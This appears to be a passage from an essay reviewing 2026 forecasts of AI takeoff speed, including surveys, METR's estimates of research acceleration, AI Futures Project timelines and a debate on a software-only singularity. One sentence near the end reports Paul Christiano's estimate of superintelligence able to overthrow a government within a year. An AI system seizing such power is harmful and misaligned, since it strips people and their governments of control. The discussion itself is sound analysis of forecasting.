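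Researchers' expectations of how long AI would stay at human level hardly changed between surveys. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, they gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching that level. Their estimate stayed the same even though, after a year of surprising progress, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

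These answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for an even chance was 2116 instead of 2047, though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. That 69-year difference is three times as long as the gap we are trying to estimate. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, and people who think such questions are pointless may be less likely to answer. Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller worried about this when they surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers for *Superintelligence*. In their invitation, reprinted in their *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), they asked for a reply "even (or especially)" from those who thought the exercise futile.

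### A forecast of threefold acceleration

METR (2025) asked more directly about speed in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, published that August. It surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If the earlier growth was tenfold a year, that would mean a millionfold increase in two years.

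The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts put the chance of acceleration above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They apparently saw a large difference between doing a research project well and doing a researcher's whole job.

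METR later estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. That is less than threefold, but the two figures have different baselines. The pilot's baseline ended at the start of 2024, a few months before progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up by about 90%. If both speedups apply in full, progress at Anthropic is now $1.9 \times 1.9$, or 3.6 times as fast as before 2024. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, overall progress is 2.7 times as fast. Both results are probably too high, because METR's "before" period may include some of the faster progress. The pace would also have to last for two years, and METR measured it only on well-specified tasks. Still, the 8% forecast already looks too low, although the forecasts can't be scored until the end of 2028.

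### Forecasts made in 2026

In a newer survey, conducted in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). Assuming that this happens in the 21st century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that AI passed the average person on technical tests in December 2022. Counting from then, the survey's dates still imply 24 to 27 years in the human range. Much of that length comes from the requirement that AI outperform these professionals in every such occupation, since the slowest one sets the date.

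In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gave a very different answer. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the best human experts at almost all mental tasks. All the authors think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. They give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

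One of their methods extends the recent trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) and puts SAR in July or September 2027. Another extends the speed-ups that researchers report from using AI and puts it in mid-2028. For their most elaborate method, they ran their existing model of AI progress many times and kept only the runs in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, to match their interpretation of METR's findings. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027.

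Three months earlier, even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. Such a surprise is a reason to doubt the model as well as its old settings, and they say they don't yet know why it was wrong. The result is also sensitive to which runs are included, since the predicted date moved later when they kept only runs that also showed a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

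That same month, Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind over the previous three months. Early in 2026 he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best people at AI research within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field soon after, by 2030. In 2025 he thought AI could become superhuman by merging copies that learn on the job, but he now expects automated research to make it superhuman.

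Patel's main reason is progress in mathematics. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that there is little evidence that AI can ask profound new questions, but he thinks AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true. He also thinks many advances in AI come from persistence and from combining existing ideas. A friend of his, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

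In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects automated research to fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. That progress took OpenAI about six years, so AI would have to improve about six times as fast, which is three times the pace METR estimated at Anthropic.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower path. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years. In this scenario, AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers and real-world data keep improving AI until, for example, ten years of progress take six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies more confidence. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such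 a singularity above 50%.

The two men disagreed less than their dates suggest. Even if they agreed about everything that would happen without an intelligence explosion, raising the chance of one before 2029 from 20% to just over 50% would be enough to move the median from 2040 to before 2029. Both also thought the danger was serious enough to need a plan.

These forecasts cover different intervals:

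| Forecaster | From | To | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Better than workers at every task | Vastly better than humans | About 22 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Average person on technical tests (2022) | 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | About 27 years |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than the best AI researchers | Better than the best experts at virtually everything | Probably months |
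| Patel | Equal to the best AI researchers | Equal to the best experts in every field | Perhaps a year or two |
| Erdil | AI of late 2026 | Full automation | About 14 years |

Both short gaps begin when AI has already reached the top of the human range in AI research, so they leave out the years it took to get there.

### From AI research to every other job

Most of the disagreement is about how quickly an AI that excels at AI research would come to excel at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern only AI research and have no bearing on this step. People who expect a long gap could accept all of METR's findings, because they usually think the obstacle comes later, when AI needs data from fields where companies can't easily collect it.

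Patel replies that better learning methods tend to work everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also proved good at generating images. He adds that people improve training data mostly by filtering text and generating artificial examples, which takes skill in machine learning rather than in law or medicine. He proposes measuring general progress with tests such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objects that most of the work would be in inventing a measure that AI can't exploit.

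Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to reduce the amount of data AI needs, leading to AI that learns quickly from all kinds of experience. If so, an AI that is poor at learning from its errors on the job could help build one that is good at it. The customs assistant's successor would need fewer rejected forms to learn from, but it would still have to wait six months for its first audit.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgement. The first is choosing small experiments whose results still hold at large scale, which a company can check. The second is knowing whether a better score means a more useful AI, which is much harder to check. In the adapted model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, but in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate. Nobody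 has measured the rates of improvement well enough to choose between these two assumptions.

### How well forecasters have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had already scored three times that by September.

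Grace and colleagues' respondents made a larger mistake. In 2023 they thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three years.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, at first overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would take about a year and a half.

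Their dates have also moved back and forth. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), changes since April 2025 had moved their median for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because of improvements to their model rather than new evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed, but in November the forecasts changed sharply. Erdil has also changed his forecast since a 2025 interview with Patel, in which he and a colleague put AGI about three decades away.

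This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on tests and in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about how long AI will take to go from general human level to superintelligence, because nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of that. The forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress on FrontierMath could still be right that some occupations will take decades to automate.

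### Many forecasts, one report

Several well-known people published shorter forecasts in November 2026, but these forecasts were not fully independent. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason for shortening theirs, and Patel puts it first among his evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked with Patel on significant parts of his essay. By the formula for learners with correlated errors, ten forecasters whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

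If METR's estimate is wrong, so are many of these forecasts. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more computers. In one model, computing power for experiments at twice its usual trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

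Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers many times faster. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its best AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this would make researchers about 1.3 times as fast, compared with 12 times in Anthropic's emoji polls.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks people were right to shorten their forecasts but should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing much the same thing. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year.

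Many forecasters also have a stake in the answer. Company leaders can raise more money if investors expect rapid progress, and campaigners for a pause have a stronger case if superintelligence is close. But you can't always tell from someone's interests what they will say. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He was speaking as a private citizen and used the forecast to argue that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets.

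Company leaders' fairly good record in Todd's comparison may partly reflect their access to unreleased models. That access helps a lot in predicting what the public will have in six months, but much less in predicting whether AI will take one year or twenty to get from the best AI researcher's level to the best expert's level in every other field.
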